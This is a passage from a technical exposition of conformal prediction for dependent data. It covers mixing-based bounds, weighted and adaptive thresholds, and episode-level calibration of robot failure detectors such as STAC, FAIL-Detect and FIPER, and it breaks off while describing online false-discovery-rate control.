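A better bound needs some assumption about how quickly the series' dependence on its past fades. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that the distribution of a stretch of any given length doesn't depend on when it starts. To measure dependence, the paper considers two parts of the series, everything up to some moment and everything from a steps later onwards. The coefficient β(a) is the total variation distance between the true joint distribution of the two parts and the one they would have if they were independent but kept their individual distributions. A series is β-mixing if β(a) falls to zero as the gap a grows. Many standard time-series models have this property, and in some of them β(a) falls exponentially.

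The proof cuts the calibration series into blocks and compares them with independent blocks to show how closely the calibration scores follow their true distribution. Only the proof uses the blocks, so the operator runs the ordinary split procedure. If t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the series is nearly independent of its past, the bound on the excess false-alarm rate is of order √(t/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With t = 20 and n = 1,900, that is about 10 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

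#### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady improve the rate from √(t/n) to t/n by comparing shortened versions of the series. Suppose there are ten scores, of which the tenth is the new one. Deleting scores 3 to 7 leaves the list 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. Deleting scores 4 to 8 instead and moving the last two scores to the front gives the list 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. Both lists contain two consecutive scores followed by three consecutive scores, and five scores separate the two stretches in the original series. The first list ends with the new score and the second with a calibration score. If dependence fades within five steps, the two lists have nearly the same distribution, without the artificial jumps that weakened the earlier bound.

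In general, the method deletes τ scores and leaves k scores in the final stretch. The switch coefficient is

$$\Psi_{k,\tau}=d_{TV}\big((S_1,\dots,S_{n+1-\tau-k},\,S_{n+2-k},\dots,S_{n+1}),\ (S_{k+\tau+1},\dots,S_{n+1},\,S_1,\dots,S_k)\big).$$

When k is too large to leave two stretches, the coefficient compares two unbroken runs of n + 1 − τ scores, one ending with the new score and one with score k. Write $\bar\Psi_\tau$ for the average over k from 1 to n + 1. If the score function was trained on separate data and uses only the current step, the theorem states that

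$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

The first term accounts for deleting τ scores, which can move the new score's rank by at most τ places. The second is the remaining difference between the two lists. A larger τ raises the first term and usually lowers the second, and the theorem uses the τ that minimizes their sum. For a stationary series, the second term is at most 2β(τ). If the score also uses the L previous steps, the bound in terms of β becomes (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ).

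Barber and Pananjady illustrate this with a moving average, in which each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 values in a stream of independent Gaussian noise. Errors more than t steps apart share no noise values, so they are independent. They gave the forecaster the true relationship between inputs and outputs, so its prediction errors came only from this noise, and set the target coverage to 90%. In a million trials per setting, coverage was on target for t = 0 and fell short for larger t by an amount that looked proportional to t/n.

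For such a series with t = 20 and n = 1,900, the theorem limits the excess to 20/1,901, or about 1.1 percentage points. An alarm set at 5% has a false-alarm rate of at most 6.1%, which most operators could accept. But the same 1.1 points apply to an alarm set at 0.1%, whose rate could be up to 12 times its target. The pooled episodes had a similar excess for their size, as scores that stayed constant for 100 steps out of 1,900 added about 5 points at the lowest levels. (The mixing version of the theorem doesn't cover that example, because episodes that restart every 100 steps are not a stationary series.)

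No general bound could improve on this one by more than a constant factor. For any b between 0 and 1, Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary series for which the mixing bound allows an excess of at most b and the actual excess is at least b(1 − α)/4. They also prove a matching limit on how far dependence can push the false-alarm rate below α, if the scores have no ties.

Mixing is sufficient for a good result, but a series that is not mixing can also give one. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) describe a series in which each value is half the previous value plus half the result of a coin flip, counted as 0 or 1. The correlation between two values halves with each additional step between them. But if the score is a value's distance from 1/2, any later score determines all the earlier ones exactly, so the series is not mixing. They instead measure dependence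 by how much later scores would change if one past coin flip were replaced, and they prove a bound that covers this case. In a simulation of a related series with a 10% target, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with 32 calibration steps and 9.8% with 4,096.

### What the bounds leave out

The bounds for marginal coverage limit the chance of a false alarm at one future step, but an operator who watches 100 steps also needs to know how false alarms at different steps depend on each other. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The same single-step guarantee then allows very different results over 100-step episodes. If a false alarm at one step always comes with false alarms at the other 99, 1% of episodes have a false alarm. If steps are independent, 63% of episodes have at least one. If no episode has more than one false alarm, every episode has exactly one.

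The dependence length is also rarely known. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing it from knowledge of the process, from the correlation between scores at different time lags, or by trying a few values on validation data. These are sensible ways to get a working value, but correlations can miss some kinds of dependence. In a series that alternates between calm and volatile periods, successive errors can be uncorrelated even though large errors cluster. The operator should therefore look at correlations between the alarms themselves. Even these can't reveal dependence longer than the record, such as seasonal effects in a week of data.

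Zhai and colleagues study the clustering directly. If the operator calibrates on n steps and then monitors the next m, the share of false alarms among those m steps has a standard error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m},$$

where σ² is the variance of a single yes-or-no alarm plus all its covariances with alarms at other times. For independent steps, σ² = α(1 − α). In simulations of two standard models of volatile series, the actual spread was 1.40 and 1.97 times the value for independent steps. Since these factors apply to the standard error, the second series needs nearly four times as many steps as independent data for the same precision.

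The operator can estimate σ by dividing the calibration series into long blocks and comparing the share of high scores across blocks. This works if the dependence between steps fades fairly quickly. If it fades very slowly, even a huge sample may leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. In one of Zhai and colleagues' simulations, calibration and monitoring each covered more than a million steps, and the target false-alarm rate was 10%. The share of false alarms ranged from 6.0% to 15.7% in the middle 95% of runs.

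The first total variation bound and the switch-coefficient theorem hold for any series, but both become loose when the new score's distribution differs from that of most calibration scores. The other results assume that the series is stationary, or at least that all its scores have the same distribution. When a robot grips, lifts and places parcels, the distribution of its scores changes within every episode, and a longer calibration record doesn't correct this.

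### Gaps and blocks

One simple remedy is to keep only steps far enough apart. In the pooled example, the operator would keep one step from each episode, which leaves 19 exchangeable cases. In the conveyor example, keeping every 20th step leaves 95 of the 1,900 scores, and the smallest p-value becomes 1/96. This removes misleadingly small p-values but also discards information. For an alarm at 5%, it is better to keep all the steps and accept a false-alarm rate about one percentage point too high. For an alarm at 0.1%, 95 scores are too few, and the operator needs a longer record.

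A gap between training and calibration also helps when both use the same series. The first calibration steps may resemble the last training steps so closely that the detector gives them unusually low scores. Barber and Pananjady set aside the first part of the calibration stretch when proving their theorem for this situation, and an operator can leave that part out of the calibration itself.

The jackknife, which scores each case with a detector trained on all the others, needs more than a small adjustment. Jiang and colleagues simulated a moving average in which each value shared noise with the next, and predicted the next value from the two most similar past cases. With 200 steps, the jackknife's coverage fell far below the 90% target as the number of measurements per step grew. When the jackknife leaves out a step in the middle, the training data still include the steps just after it,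 which share its noise and make it easier to predict. The newest step has no later steps to train on, so its error is larger than the calibration errors.

The method leaves out of training both the calibration step and a window of steps after it, so that each calibration step is as hard to predict as the newest one. Coverage was similar to split calibration, and the prediction regions were smaller. The guarantee requires that the trained model change little when a few cases are removed, and that the window be longer than the dependence between steps lasts.

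Block methods shuffle blocks of consecutive steps instead of single steps. This preserves the dependence inside each block, but long blocks leave few units to rank, and short blocks remain dependent on their neighbours. Stocker and colleagues tried blocks of two and three steps on simulated series with 300 calibration steps. Coverage fell visibly short of the 90% target on all three stationary series, while ordinary split calibration came close to it. Dependence may not explain the shortfall, since their forecaster used previous values as inputs and should have left nearly independent errors in at least the simplest series. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that blocks make an alarm safer.

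Another possible remedy is to choose a score whose values depend less on one another. If the score is the error of a forecast based on recent steps, a good forecaster removes much of the resemblance between neighbouring scores. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the data have very long memory but the forecast errors are independent. However, such a score can miss a slow, steady fault. If a parcel has been slipping at a constant speed, a good forecaster will predict the next bit of slippage, so the error will be small.

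### Weights on recent steps

If conditions drift slowly, recent calibration steps are more relevant than old ones. The operator can give each calibration score a weight between 0 and 1 and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. A common choice is exponential decay, where the latest step has weight 1 and each earlier step has, say, 99% of the weight of the step after it.

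*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the corresponding version of the total variation bound, in which each distance counts in proportion to its weight. Low weights on steps unlike the new one therefore reduce the possible excess. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the bound holds for any joint distribution, provided that the weights are fixed in advance and none exceeds the weight of the new case. If the data turn out to be exchangeable after all, the weights do not invalidate the guarantee. (Weights that correct for a known change in the mix of cases are a different tool, covered later.)

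Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. With 1% decay per step, the weights add up to at most 100, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1/101 however long the record is. Recency weights can also make temporal dependence worse, because the most heavily weighted steps are also the most alike. In the example with constant scores, an operator who kept adding recent steps to the calibration set would soon be comparing each new step with others from the same episode. These all have the same score, so even a badly failing episode would get high p-values.

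Another weakness appears when a change is abrupt. Stocker and colleagues shifted the mean of a series by one standard deviation of its noise at the first test step. Coverage fell from 90% to about 84% with ordinary calibration and to 81% with a window of the last 50 calibration steps, because all 50 came from before the change. They report that exponential and linear weights kept coverage near 90%. This is hard to explain from their description, which applies those weights only to steps before the change, because fixed weights on those steps can't account for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

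### Adaptive thresholds

An adaptive threshold responds to the alarms themselves. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the calibration scores can stay fixed while the level changes after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-A_t).$$

Here A_t is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, and each step without an alarm makes it slightly more likely. At a level below zero the alarm never sounds, and at a level of 1 or more it always does, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that after T steps, the share of steps with an alarm differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 2 percentage points.

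This result requires no assumption about the data, so it is useful for series that are neither stationary nor mixing. But it controls the long-run share of steps that raise an alarm, whether true or false. A rule that raised an alarm at every 20th step, regardless of what the robot did, would also satisfy a 5% guarantee.

Suppose the conveyor monitor has 1,900 calibration scores, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005. A belt then breaks, and every score from then on is higher than all the calibration scores. The alarm sounds for 11 steps in a row, each time lowering the level by 0.00475, until the level falls below zero. The alarm then stays silent for 12 steps, sounds once, and after that sounds at every 20th step for as long as the belt stays broken. Because the threshold has adapted to the fault, the long-run alarm rate is exactly 5%, the same as on a healthy machine.

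This behaviour is useful in forecasting, where the ranges should suit the new conditions. When Stocker and colleagues shifted the mean of their series, adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to about 90%, as did a method that keeps replacing old forecast errors with new ones. For an outlier alarm, however, the shift may be the fault it is meant to detect. The operator can avoid this problem by updating the level only on steps that a person has confirmed as normal. Someone must then check quiet steps as well as alarms, since the update depends on both.

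*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) combines weights and adaptation with time-series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. The method compares each observation with forecasts made one to 15 steps earlier. For each of the 15 horizons, it computes a weighted conformal p-value from past forecast errors. Every ten steps, it adjusts the weights to spread recent p-values more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be under normal conditions. The weights must add up to more than 99 so that p-values can go as low as 0.01. The final score is the median of the 15 p-values.

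Martinez Gil and colleagues present this score as a false-alarm rate, but the theory supports a weaker claim. The bound for weighted p-values requires fixed weights, and this method learns its weights from the same series. The method also takes the median of 15 p-values. Even if all 15 were valid, their median could be α or less with probability up to 15α/8. This is because at least eight of them would have to be α or less, and the expected number that are is at most 15α.

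The method did well on seven public collections of series. With Chronos, one of three forecasting models tested, its average F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.912, compared with 0.863 for fixed conformal calibration with the same forecasts. The false-alarm rates were 7.7% and 11.1%, respectively. However, these figures use the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the labelled test data, which an operator wouldn't have. This version of F1 also gives credit for a whole anomalous stretch if the detector flags any step in it, so missing the other steps doesn't lower the score.

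Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that their method detects a transition but "then quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. This is an advantage if somebody responds to the first alarm. An operator can make a response more likely by keeping the alarm on until a person clears it, and by leaving all steps after an alarm out of calibration until someone has checked them. Neither measure helps with a fault that develops too slowly to set off the alarm, such as gradual bearing wear. Keeping an old, fixed calibration set alongside the adaptive one would catch some of these faults, but would also cause more false alarms when conditions drift harmlessly.

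The parcel robot's operator can avoid the problem of dependent steps more easily, because the robot starts afresh with every episode. Ward and colleagues give each trajectory a single score, so their alarm requires only that whole trajectories be exchangeable, even if the steps within each one are strongly dependent.

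## Setting alarms for whole episodes

When the arm stops at every alarm, its operator needs to know how many normal episodes it will interrupt. This can't be calculated from the false-alarm rate per step alone, because it also depends on how the alarms cluster. Suppose the rate is 5% and each episode has 100 steps. If a normal episode has alarms at either every step or none, 5% of normal episodes contain a false alarm. If the steps are independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% do. Many real scores fall between these cases. For example, if an episode consists of ten independent blocks of ten steps, and each block has alarms at either every step or none, the share is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

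A Bonferroni correction, which tests each step at 0.05/100 = 0.0005, would keep the share of normal episodes with a false alarm at or below 5%, however the steps depend on each other. But it requires at least 1,999 calibration episodes, because the steps of one episode don't count as separate cases. And if either every step in an episode raises an alarm or none does, testing at this level interrupts only 0.05% of normal episodes, a hundredth of the rate the operator would accept, and misses more faults than necessary.

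### One score per episode

A better remedy is to give each calibration episode a single score, the highest that any of its steps received:

1. Record n normal episodes from start to finish with the detector frozen.
2. For each episode i, note the maximum score, $M_i=\max_t S_{i,t}$.
3. Let k be α(n + 1), rounded down, and take the kth-largest maximum as the threshold c.
4. In a new episode, sound the alarm at the first step whose score is above c.

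The proof is the rank argument again, with episodes in place of single cases. The same rule produces every maximum, so if the n calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, their maxima are too, and the new maximum is above c with probability at most k/(n + 1). Some step of the new episode scores above c exactly when its maximum does, so

$$P(S_{n+1,t}>c \text{ for some } t)=P(M_{n+1}>c)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

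The proof makes no assumption about the steps within an episode, which can be identical, independent or affected by the robot's earlier mistakes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for independent episodes, but the episodes only need to be exchangeable.

With 199 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-largest maximum. If the threshold is 8.8 and a new episode reaches 8.1 at step 30 and 9.0 at step 62, the alarm sounds at step 62. Without ties, a normal episode sets off the alarm with probability exactly 10/200, or 5%. This is an average over calibration sets. For about four in five sets of 199 independent episodes, the actual rate is between 3.2% and 7.0%.

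The operator can also display a p-value that updates at every step:

$$p_t=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: M_i\ge \max_{s\le t}S_{n+1,s}\}}{n+1}.$$

The running p-value never rises during an episode, and it ends at the ordinary conformal p-value of the whole episode. The chance that it ever drops to α or below in a normal episode is therefore at most α. In the example, if nine calibration maxima are 9.0 or higher, the p-value reaches 10/200 = 0.05 at step 62, when the alarm sounds.

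The price is a smaller calibration set, as the 199 episodes contain 19,900 steps but supply only 199 maxima.

A step's score may also draw on earlier steps of the same episode, as long as the rule is fixed in advance. Römer and colleagues add up the scores in a sliding window of recent steps. In one comparison, where each step had its own threshold, single-step scores raised false alarms in most of the successful episodes. Windows greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. The false alarms probably fell because a window makes neighbouring scores more alike, which gives an episode fewer separate chances to raise one. With a threshold taken from the maxima, the false-alarm rate would stay within its limit despite isolated spikes, but the spikes would raise the threshold and hide real faults.

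### Stopping at the first alarm

The calibration episodes all ran to the end, but the operator stops a monitored episode when the alarm sounds. The maximum of a stopped episode covers only the steps up to the alarm, so it is not comparable with the calibration maxima, and this might seem to undermine the guarantee.

We can see that it doesn't by comparing two copies of a normal episode with the same parcels, lighting and random choices by the policy. One copy has a monitor that stops the arm at the first alarm, and the other has no monitor. The copies are identical up to the first score above c, because until then the monitor only reads scores. The monitored copy therefore has an alarm exactly when the unmonitored copy's maximum score is above c. The unmonitored copy is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so this happens with probability at most α.

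The argument fails if the monitor affects the episode before the alarm, for example if the arm slows down as the score rises or a worried operator steps in at 8.5. The detector's computing time can also affect the episode. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, timed two robot failure detectors at 1.45 seconds and at most 0.04 seconds per step. If an arm has to wait for the slower detector, it may move differently than it did in calibration episodes without it. The operator can avoid this difference by also running the detector during calibration and ignoring its output.

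The guarantee limits the share of normal episodes with a false alarm, not the number of alarms in each. If the operator clears an alarm and restarts the arm, the guarantee does not cover the rest of the episode. Reusing monitored episodes for calibration is also risky. If the operator leaves out the normal episodes that the alarm stopped, the top 5% of maxima will be missing from the calibration data. A new 5% threshold based on the remaining episodes would stop about 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of normal episodes.

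The same two-copy argument lets researchers test detectors on recordings. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Christopher Agia and colleagues recorded complete robot episodes, labelled each one as a success or a failure, then ran their detectors on every step to find the first alarm. A live monitor that didn't disturb the robot would have raised its first alarm at the same step.

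### Thresholds that change during an episode

Calibrating on maxima doesn't help detect faults in phases that normally score low. Suppose the parcel robot's score averages 2 while it lifts and 6 while it grips. If a parcel slips during lifting and the score rises to 5, an alarm with a threshold of 8.8 doesn't go off.

A time-varying threshold follows the normal rise and fall of the scores. To build one, the operator divides the normal episodes into two groups. The first group supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a measure of spread $s_t$. For each episode in the second group, the operator then computes

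$$R_i=\max_t\frac{S_{i,t}-\mu_t}{s_t},$$

the furthest that the episode rose above the average curve, in units of the usual spread. If r is the kth-largest of these values, the threshold at step t is $\mu_t+r\,s_t$.

Once the first group is fixed, R is a fixed rule that turns an episode into a number, as the maximum is, and an episode crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its R is above r. The proof for maxima therefore applies unchanged, with n as the size of the second group. A badly estimated curve reduces power, but the guarantee remains valid. If the spread is 0.5 for lifting and 1 for gripping, and r = 3.4, the threshold is 3.7 during lifting and 9.4 during gripping, and the slipping parcel sets off the alarm.

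Xu and colleagues use such a band in FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The band's width is either the same at every step or proportional to the largest deviation at that step in the first group, after they exclude the most extreme episodes. Their printed formula for R subtracts the score from the average, so it measures how far scores fall below the curve. An upper threshold needs the opposite sign, so anyone who implements the band from the paper should check the sign. Römer and colleagues use the absolute difference, which is valid but a little too conservative because unusually low scores can also widen the band.

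A separate 95% threshold taken from the calibration scores at each step also follows their rise and fall. But it limits only the false-alarm rate per step, so the rate per episode could still be 5% or 99.4%. Römer and colleagues tried all three kinds of threshold in their detector, FIPER, on five robot tasks and averaged the results over ten target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | What it is designed to limit | False alarms, share of successes | Failures detected | Average time of alarm, share of maximum episode length |
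|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from maxima | Episode rate | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Band | Episode rate | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | Step rate | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Even the first two thresholds had false-alarm rates above their targets, which averaged 5.5%. Most test episodes took place under deliberately changed conditions, such as different block sizes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Compared with the band, the separate thresholds increased both the share of failures detected and the share of successes with false alarms by 19 percentage points.

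Römer and colleagues favour the separate thresholds because they warn earlier, and argue that the stricter ones detect failures more than they predict them. Early warning can be worth many false alarms, for example in surgery. But an operator can also make the band more sensitive by raising α, and then knows what false-alarm rate to expect under normal conditions.

Bands work best when normal episodes follow a similar schedule. If the arm sometimes needs a second attempt at a grip, some of its gripping scores are compared with the part of the curve meant for lifting. Such episodes have large values of R, and if they are common, they widen the band for every episode. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks that a robot can complete on several schedules.

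### Episodes of unequal length

The proof also covers episodes of different lengths, as long as the calibration episodes and the new one come from the same mix. But long episodes have more chances to produce a high score, so they trigger false alarms more often. Suppose half of the normal episodes last 50 steps and half last 150, and the steps are independent. A threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% then causes false alarms in about 2.5% of the short episodes and 7.5% of the long ones.

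If the operator knows beforehand which episodes will be long, perhaps from the number of parcels in an order, they can calibrate long and short episodes separately. They can't choose the threshold based on an episode's final length, because nobody knows it while the robot is still working.

Another problem with bands is that few calibration episodes may reach the later steps. Ending the band early would leave the slowest episodes unmonitored from that point, and those are often the ones that fail. Römer and colleagues mention padding short episodes, for instance by repeating the last score. The operator could instead hold the average and the spread constant after the last step that a reasonable number of episodes reached. Either rule preserves the guarantee if the operator fixes it before looking at the second group and applies it to every episode.

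### Three failure detectors for robots

STAC, the detector from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, monitors policies that plan several actions at once. In a standard setting, the policy plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and plans again, so successive plans overlap for 8 actions. STAC samples each plan many times and measures the statistical distance between the old and new samples of the overlapping actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, gives the example of a robot that might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but shouldn't jitter between the two.

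STAC's score is the sum of all these distances since the start of the episode. Distances can't be negative, so the sum never falls, and an episode's maximum score is its final total. Calibrating on the final totals of successful episodes, as Agia does, is therefore the same as using the maximum-score method.

FAIL-Detect scores the robot's observations. Its best score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. A familiar observation gives typical noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to give values that are too large. The score is the sum of the network's squared output values.

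FIPER scores both observations and actions. For observations, one network is trained to match the output of a second, random network on data from successful episodes, and the score is its error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. For actions, FIPER samples a batch of plans and measures their entropy, which is higher when the plans are scattered than when they cluster around a few options. The alarm sounds only when both scores are above their thresholds at the same step, so its false-alarm rate is no higher than that of either score alone.

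If an alarm goes off when either of two monitors flags something, its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates. An operator could keep the combined rate to at most 5% by calibrating each monitor at 2.5%.

All three detectors calibrate only on successful episodes, so their guarantees limit false alarms among successes like those in the calibration set. For STAC, Agia and colleagues also manually removed successful episodes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter or a damaged box lid. This makes the alarm more sensitive to clumsy behaviour, but the guarantee no longer covers clumsy successes. Their test labels record only whether the robot completed the task, so an alarm during one of these episodes counts as false.

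They also tried to save effort by calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, but false alarms rose significantly. The policy makes small errors that lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations, so even its successful runs looked unusual by comparison.

Römer and colleagues also depart from the theory by using the same episodes to train FIPER's observation network and to calibrate it. They acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets. As with any network trained on its calibration cases, new successful episodes may set off the alarm too often.

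### Small calibration sets and plain quantiles

STAC, as Agia describes it, and FAIL-Detect use the plain 95% quantile instead of the kth-largest value. This quantile is the smallest calibration value that is at least as large as 95% of the calibration values. Using it amounts to leaving out the 1s added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value formula, so the two methods' false-alarm level is only approximate.

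| Values used to set the threshold | False-alarm rate, correct rule | False-alarm rate, plain quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (STAC, real robot) | No threshold possible | 9.1% |
| 12 (FAIL-Detect, smallest real set) | No threshold possible | 7.7% |
| 23 (FAIL-Detect, largest real set) | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 50 (STAC, simulation) | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 629 (FAIL-Detect, one simulated task) | 4.9% | 5.1% |

These are average rates for exchangeable episodes without ties. They can be higher if the software interpolates between two calibration values, as many quantile functions do. The FAIL-Detect counts include only the episodes used to set the width of the band, because others were used to compute the average curve. Five of the eight calibration setups for real robots had fewer than the 19 episodes needed for a 5% alarm.

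In the formal statement, FIPER's constant threshold uses the correct rule, but its band uses the plain quantile. The real-robot tests had ten calibration episodes, which can support a level no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%. Of the ten target rates from 1% to 10%, they could therefore support only the 10% target. The 50 episodes used in simulation were still too few for the 1% target.

### What the robot studies measured

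The table shows results for STAC at a target of 5% and for FIPER averaged over its ten targets. The FIPER rows use separate thresholds for each step, which Römer and colleagues chose for their main results.

| Detector and task | Calibration episodes | False alarms, share of successes | Failures detected | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box, familiar sizes (simulated) | 50 | 6% | 100% | 7.2 s |
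| STAC, closing a box, changed sizes (simulated) | 50 | 7% | 99% | 14.7 s |
| STAC, pushing a chair (real) | 10 | 10% | 80% | 9.8 s |
| FIPER, sorting blocks (simulated) | 50 | 43% | 75% | 32% of maximum length |
| FIPER, stacking blocks (simulated) | 50 | 38% | 84% | 28% of maximum length |
| FIPER, pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 50 | 56% | 98% | 32% of maximum length |
| FIPER, folding a rope (real) | 10 | 30% | 100% | 33% of maximum length |
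| FIPER, pushing a chair (real) | 10 | 7% | 100% | 27% of maximum length |

The alarm times run from the start of the episode because the studies did not label when each failure began. An alarm at 14.7 seconds could have come one second or ten seconds after the first mistake.

The simulated results for STAC are close to the target. The 10% rate for the real chair comes from one false alarm in ten successful episodes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. FIPER's false-alarm rates are far above their targets on four of the five tasks. Changed conditions, shared training data and thresholds that limit only the false-alarm rate per step could all contribute, but these results don't separate their effects. The detection figures may also be optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by how well it did on these same tasks.

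#### Novelty without failure

The box-closing test included detectors that measured how much the current image differed from those in the calibration episodes. One of them, which used the policy's internal representation, flagged 2% of successful episodes with familiar boxes and 100% of those with changed boxes. The changed boxes were outliers, so it worked as a novelty detector, but it was useless for detecting failures on those boxes because it raised an alarm even when the policy succeeded.

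STAC avoids this problem by monitoring the policy's behaviour, but it misses failures in which the robot behaves consistently. In tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted off course, it detected 44% of failures. Agia therefore combines it with a vision-language model that assesses from a video of the episode whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm. It detected 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In the box-closing tests shown in the table, Sentinel had a false-alarm rate of 13%, compared with 6% for STAC alone. The vision-language model has no conformal threshold, so STAC's guarantee doesn't extend to the combination.

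#### Detecting failures by their length

A successful episode can end as soon as the task is complete, while a failed one may continue until time runs out. STAC's score grows throughout an episode, so a failed episode can cross the threshold just by lasting longer. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sliding windows and concluded that running totals detect failures mainly because failed episodes are longer.

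Xu and colleagues found similar delays when they reran STAC in simulation. When the robot had to put a square nut on a peg, successful episodes took 151 steps on average, and STAC's alarm came after 352. When they replaced its constant threshold with a band, the average alarm came after 119 steps, and their accuracy measure rose from 0.38 to 0.76. This measure consists mostly of the detection rate when most episodes succeed, and about 90% did here, so the detection rate must have risen from between 31% and 42% to between 73% and 84%.

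With the band, alarms came earlier on average in all eight comparisons, but accuracy fell in three. In one of these, a task in which two arms pass each other a hammer after the camera has moved, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46.

A clock is a useful baseline for any failure detector. If the novelty score is the number of steps so far, the maximum-score method sets a time limit that at most a share α of successful episodes exceed. This alarm has the same guarantee as any other and catches every failure that lasts beyond the limit. A more elaborate detector is worth using only if it catches more failures than the clock or catches them sooner.

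#### FAIL-Detect under changed conditions

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. For one type of policy in simulation, they used 747 to 989 successful episodes per task to calibrate the band, and 1,000 to 2,000 episodes to test it. The real tasks had 17 to 30 calibration episodes and 20 or 50 test episodes.

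Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are based on the best of several scores for each test, so an operator who had to choose a score beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

The real robot was more sensitive to changed conditions. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, a band calibrated on familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. They also tried calibrating bands on successes from the new conditions. This restores the basis for the guarantee, but the operator has to know about the change and collect successful episodes before relying on the alarm.

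#### A score for generalist policies

More recently, researchers have looked for scores that suit generalist policies, which learn many tasks from large collections of robot data. These policies can often handle unfamiliar scenes, so an unusual image is weak evidence of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement within a small group of models trained on the same data.

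Each model generates a plan by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. At each step, the method compares the directions in which two models would move the same unfinished plan. It squares the difference, gives more weight to later steps and averages over all pairs of models. High disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine what to do. If a task simply allows several good plans, the models should all have learned the same options, so their disagreement can stay low.

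Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that this score detects failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Overall accuracy counts missed failures and false alarms together, so an operator can't tell from this figure how often the alarm would stop a normal episode. Because the score is one number per step, an operator could calibrate it on its highest value in each normal episode, like any other score.

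## Monitoring a continuing stream of episodes

Once every episode has a single score, the operator can compute one p-value per episode. A working robot may produce 1,000 p-values a week for years, and the operator has to decide which episodes to flag and whether the stream as a whole has changed. Suppose a worn gripper raises the scores slightly, so that p-values that used to spread evenly between 0 and 1 now spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. An alarm that flags p-values below 0.05 catches only one in five of these episodes. But ten p-values in a row below 0.25 would be strong evidence of a change, because the chance of that on a healthy robot is about one in a million.

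### A budget for false discoveries

Unlike BH, online FDR procedures decide on each episode before the next one arrives. They keep the FDR of all decisions so far at or below α. Most of them keep an error budget, which each test reduces and each flag, counted as a discovery, increases.

Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, describe one such rule, LORD, as an online version of BH. Each episode has its own limit, and the operator flags the episode if its p-value is at or below that limit. The sum of all limits so far, divided by the number of flags (or by 1 if there are none), must never exceed α. This ratio is a cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false alarms, much like the estimate BH uses.

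One way to meet this condition is to start with a budget w₀, smaller than α, and spread it over all future episodes in shrinking shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1. The first flag adds α − w₀ to the budget and each later flag adds α, spread over the following episodes in the same shares. If the jth flag comes at episode ρⱼ, the limit for episode t is

$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\rho_1} + \alpha\sum_{j\ge 2}\gamma_{t-\rho_j},$$

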